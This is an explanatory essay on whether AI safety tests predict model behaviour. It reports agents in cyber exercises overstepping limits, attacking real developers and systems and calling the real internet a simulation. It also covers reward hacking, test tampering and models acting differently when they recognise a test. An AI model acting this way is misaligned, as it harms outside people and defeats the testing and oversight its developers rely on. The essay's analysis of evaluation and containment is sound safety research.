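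But some agents had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended and overstepped anyway. The five other models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, so open access wasn't enough to cause one, although a true rate of a few percent could easily produce no cases in so few runs. The Mythos 5 agent also had reason to know better. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real." It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

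Earlier reward hacking had made this general kind of failure foreseeable. Models had been tampering with tests and searching for hidden answers for more than a year. Four days before the first of the 19 actions, AISI published an article on cheating that described a close precedent. A configuration mistake had made an exercise impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. OpenAI also had precedents in May and early July.

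The form and scale of the incidents were harder to foresee. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behavior, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, agents in its tests were deceiving real people, to an extent and severity that AISI says it did not anticipate. Nobody could have predicted which 10 of the 122 runs would go wrong.

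Testers could have prevented most of the harm without such a precise forecast. Expecting agents to look for shortcuts outside the exercise would have been reason enough to restrict their internet access and watch the runs live, as AISI is now doing. AISI has also adopted the principle, recommended by Narayanan and Kapoor, that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

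Applying the principle is difficult even for specialists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design of the network that AISI used for its December results, but a misconfigured router in that network still let the models reach protected systems much more easily than AISI had intended.

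## Whether safety tests still predict behavior as models improve

Containment sometimes fails, so companies also want to predict how a model will behave if nothing stops it. Testers put the model in thousands of situations, count how often it misbehaves, and use that rate to forecast its behavior in deployment. This method, called failure prediction, works only under certain conditions.

Testers need enough runs to see rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability r in each run, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is still 5% when r is about 3/n. A clean record therefore can't rule out a rate that low. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000.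 At that rate, a company that runs a million tasks a month would see about 55 such actions each month.

The test situations also have to resemble real use, and the model has to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. A health inspector learns little about a restaurant if the cooks wash their hands only when they recognize her.

### What an observer can rule out

Even a model that never recognizes a test may surprise people in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new setting from watching it in a familiar one. They call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Their main theorem makes assumptions that favor the observer:

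- The agent picks the decision that its world model rates highest.
- That world model is right about what each decision does in the familiar setting.
- The observer has seen the results of every decision there and knows what the agent is trying to maximize.
- She knows exactly what will be different in the new setting.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The patients fall into five equally common groups that nobody can tell apart in advance:

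| Group | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Low | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Low | Works | Fails |
| 4 | High | Works | Works |
| 5 | Low | Fails | Fails |

The AI now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which leaves everyone with high blood pressure. The observer knows how groups 1 and 4 respond, because their blood pressure was already high. She has never seen the other three groups in that condition, so treatment A could work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment B for 40% to 100%. The AI may have learned a model of the disease in which B is better for these patients, or one in which A is. Both models fit everything it has done so far, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

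She can rule out A only if the worst case for B is better than the best case for A:

P(high, B works) > P(high, A works) + P(low)

Here that would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. But suppose that 80% of the original patients had high blood pressure and responded to the treatments as groups 1 and 4 do. B would then work for at least 80% of patients and A for at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. She can rule out more when the new condition was more common in the familiar setting.

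Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in several settings narrows the possibilities. If the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong, or if it pursues a proxy closely related to the intended goal, the observer can still infer something, but less. She can't rule anything out if she knows of no connection between the proxy and the goal. She also can't rule anything out if the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no matter how much she has watched it before.

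None of this gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. The theorem assumes a competent agent, because a confused one might do anything. Capability matters indirectly, since people send better agents into situations that nobody has tested. The theorem also applies only to observers who can't look inside the agent. Because it covers worst cases, an observer's best guess may often be right even when she can't prove it. A tester who thinks of the second drug can also try it.

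### How often models recognize a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can search this text for remarks about being tested. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a September 2025 study of OpenAI's o3, and OpenAI returned to the results in a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Before any safety training, o3 went through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety tests. During that stage, the share of safety tests in which o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't simply making the remark everywhere.

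Two comparisons in the system card for GPT-6 Astra also show an increase:

| Setting | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests during o3's training | 2% | 20.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, at equal reasoning effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend from 2% to 41%. Each row compares only two points. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, its rate in Apollo's tests reached 50.6%.

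A low rate on a safety test is harder to interpret than a high one. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 remarked on how people might be grading or overseeing it in 54.9% of runs late in one training stage, but in only 2.7% by release. Misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such remarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than Sol's, so counts based on written reasoning may miss a growing share of cases.

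### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a safety test may still behave the same way, just as a cook who always washes his hands will do so whether or not he spots the inspector. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test and its tendency to change its behavior in response can differ substantially.

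Some models do behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this recognition affected how often o3 misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on a set of Anthropic's tests, but when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Suppressing that signal can have side effects, so 8% is only a rough estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

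Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic simulated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might cause less harm on the real internet, but Anthropic is cautious about concluding this.

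During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run and added evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore doesn't explain its behavior very well, and testers who discard every run in which a model calls its environment a simulation could be discarding the wrong ones.

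*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish between kinds of test recognition, because a model that thinks someone is testing its abilities may act differently from one that suspects a safety test. If so, testers can't correct their results with a fixed adjustment. They would need to know which kind of test the model thought it was taking.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

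One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes the beginnings of recent conversations with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. It searches those replies for new kinds of misbehavior and estimates how common each kind will be after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI compares those estimates with the rates in real conversations.

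OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of tools, across about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company's forecasting method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, and it also uncovered hidden misbehavior. Williams and colleagues found that the method also gave useful forecasts with public collections of chats, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private data.

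This is direct evidence that people can forecast some failures of a new model before anyone uses it. But predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting its size, and the method works best for failures common enough to show up in a sample. It also relies on what people asked the previous model to do. If people give a better model harder work, the old conversations won't include that work, and the forecast may miss failures on it.

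Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat because the tools' responses must be simulated too. In OpenAI's coding simulation, another language model made up those responses. When a judge model compared an original run with Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The simulation covered only the last turn of each task, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

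### Reading internal states

Belrose and Pope's case for optimism rests partly on developers' full access to a model's weights. The same access lets researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test, even when it doesn't write that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. In all six models, the best probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5.

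The probes show that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the difference could be as superficial as formatting. A probe that scores near 0.7 would also misclassify many individual prompts. Probing is more useful when researchers can change the internal signal and see whether behavior changes, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also examined internal states in its study of the summer's incidents, and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Researchers did this work after the incidents, when they already knew which runs to examine. So far, these methods have been more useful for interpreting test results than for predicting new failures.

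### AI systems that test and correct other models

Automated auditors can try far more situations than human testers. One is Petri, an open-source tool in which a language model plays out long conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. Anthropic used a similar system to build a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight Claude models tested carried it out. That could mean the models are safe or that the test can't detect the problem, so Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flawed rewards. That variant attacked in 38% of runs, which shows the test can detect a model inclined to attack.

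AI systems can also look for ways to fix the faults that tests reveal. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

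For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five tests of the fault. It never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues measured success on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

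If a method raises a score from 60% to 90%, for example, it closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a method that closes 90% of one gap and none of the other scores zero. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

They then used a test that the agents didn't know about, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehavior in nearly all of the Petri audits. But when the agents optimized for only one test of a fault, the improvement didn't carry over. A good score on a single test is therefore weak evidence about the fault it is supposed to measure, especially after someone has trained the model to improve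 that score.

The agents also did better than people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it somewhat overstates how well their method works.

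Their success shows that AI can speed up the repair of faults people can already measure. But people chose all ten faults and supplied the tests, so it doesn't show that AI can find faults nobody has thought to measure. In a further experiment with models of 32 and 72 billion weights, the agents optimized directly for scores from Petri. Those scores then became a proxy goal, so Petri could no longer independently check the result.

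### Whether the tools gave warning in advance

These tools didn't predict the most serious failures of 2026. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Its models went wrong in hacking exercises that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, a combination Anthropic had never tested.

Anthropic had reported milder cases, in which Mythos Preview searched for users' passwords and Claude Fable 5 convinced itself to fix prices in a simulated business.

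Safety tests did give one weak sign of the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it, and one without them. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

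After an incident, developers can build a test for that failure, but the test may be of little use in predicting the next one. Astra passed OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face breach but still attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Internal tests gave OpenAI a reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. Withholding it may have prevented harm, but it also means nobody can compare the tests' predictions with how the model would have behaved after release.
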